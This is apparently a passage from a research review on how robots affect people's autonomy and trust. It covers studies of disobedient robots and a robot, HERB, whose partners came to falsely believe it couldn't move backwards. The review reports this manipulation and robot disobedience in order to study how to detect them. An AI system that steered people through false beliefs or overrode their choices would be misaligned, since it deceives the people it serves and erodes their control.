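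*Preserving Sense of Agency* gives some support for letting people set the robot's behaviour beforehand. Participants rated how in control they would feel with four kinds of household robot. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved that feeling, even though it then acted by itself. But for riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritised the user's control.

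### Can trust ratings detect lost autonomy?

There is much less research on how robots affect people's autonomy than on trust. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found only 22 empirical studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Most used questionnaires about autonomy as a psychological need (the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's own values) or measured the sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects). Researchers often measure the sense of agency through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the delay between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is.

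Several of the studies bear on guidance:

- In a survey of people who had worked with collaborative robots, help given only when needed went with more autonomy than constant help or none.
- When a delivery robot displayed its own predicted path, people's sense of agency rose. When it displayed the path it predicted for the person, their sense of agency fell, because they felt pressure to follow it even though nobody had told them to.
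- A robot in an educational game for children with diabetes increased their sense of autonomy by offering choices, acknowledging their mood and using situations from their own lives. In a separate study of a learning companion, offering choices alone had no discernible effect.

The delivery-robot result suggests that HERB may do better to tell people about its camera than to tell them which way to turn. But in their review, Glawe and colleagues found no factor that consistently raised or lowered autonomy or agency. They didn't formally assess the quality of the studies. Most of the studies covered short tasks, so the review can't show what months of guidance would do.

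These instruments also measure a feeling, and people can lose the ability to act for their own reasons without noticing. For example, someone who takes the wine glass after watching a robot deliberately drop bottles would probably still feel fully in control.

Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of what we want to know. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on robots that disobey. Participants told a robot avatar which box to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. Some robots occasionally took a different box, either to improve the participant's result or with no effect on it. The researchers measured trust with a game after the task.

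People generally trusted the helpful disobedient robots more than those whose disobedience changed nothing, except when a robot disobeyed to prevent losses but did so unreliably. This comparison doesn't show that people trust a helpful disobedient robot more than an obedient one. The task also had an agreed measure of "better", because everyone could see the points, while HERB's partner has no such score.

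In the first two experiments, people felt more in control with robots whose disobedience changed nothing, but in the last two they felt more in control with the helpful robots. Ratings of the helpful robots' cooperativeness formed two clusters, so an average would describe hardly anyone.

Trust and perceived control were probably weakly related in the study by Woźniak and colleagues, so their conclusion that the two were unrelated is a little too strong. In the study's *Supplementary Materials S3* (2026), the correlation is significant for only 2 of 14 robots, and in both cases the robot's disobedience made no difference to the result. But the reported p-values imply about 40 people per experiment, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Eleven of the 14 correlations are positive, with an average of about 0.16. A correlation of that size would mean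 that trust explains less than 3% of the differences in how much control people felt they had.

Trust ratings can therefore detect influence that people notice and resent. For example, people gave HERB lower ratings when it never gave way. But ratings are unlikely to detect influence that goes unnoticed or brings results people like, and successful manipulation does both. People's feelings of responsibility can also change while the work goes well. Woźniak's *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* describes a follow-up in which people controlled a real humanoid robot remotely. Assistance made them more efficient, but the more the robot did by itself, the less responsible they felt for the outcome.

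Experimenters could measure some of what trust ratings miss. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* recommends recording reactance, the resistance and irritation people feel when something threatens their freedom to decide. This would help identify people who comply resentfully, but not those who never noticed the influence.

For them, the method in the chatbot study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, looks more promising. It measures how far people's beliefs shift during a conversation and whether disclosing the manipulation reduces the effect. Researchers could ask HERB's partners before and after the task what the robot can do and which way of turning is better, then explain the robot's policy and let them choose again. The participants who decided that HERB couldn't move backwards might have given it the highest trust rating, but their answers would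 show that they had reached Goal A because of a false belief.
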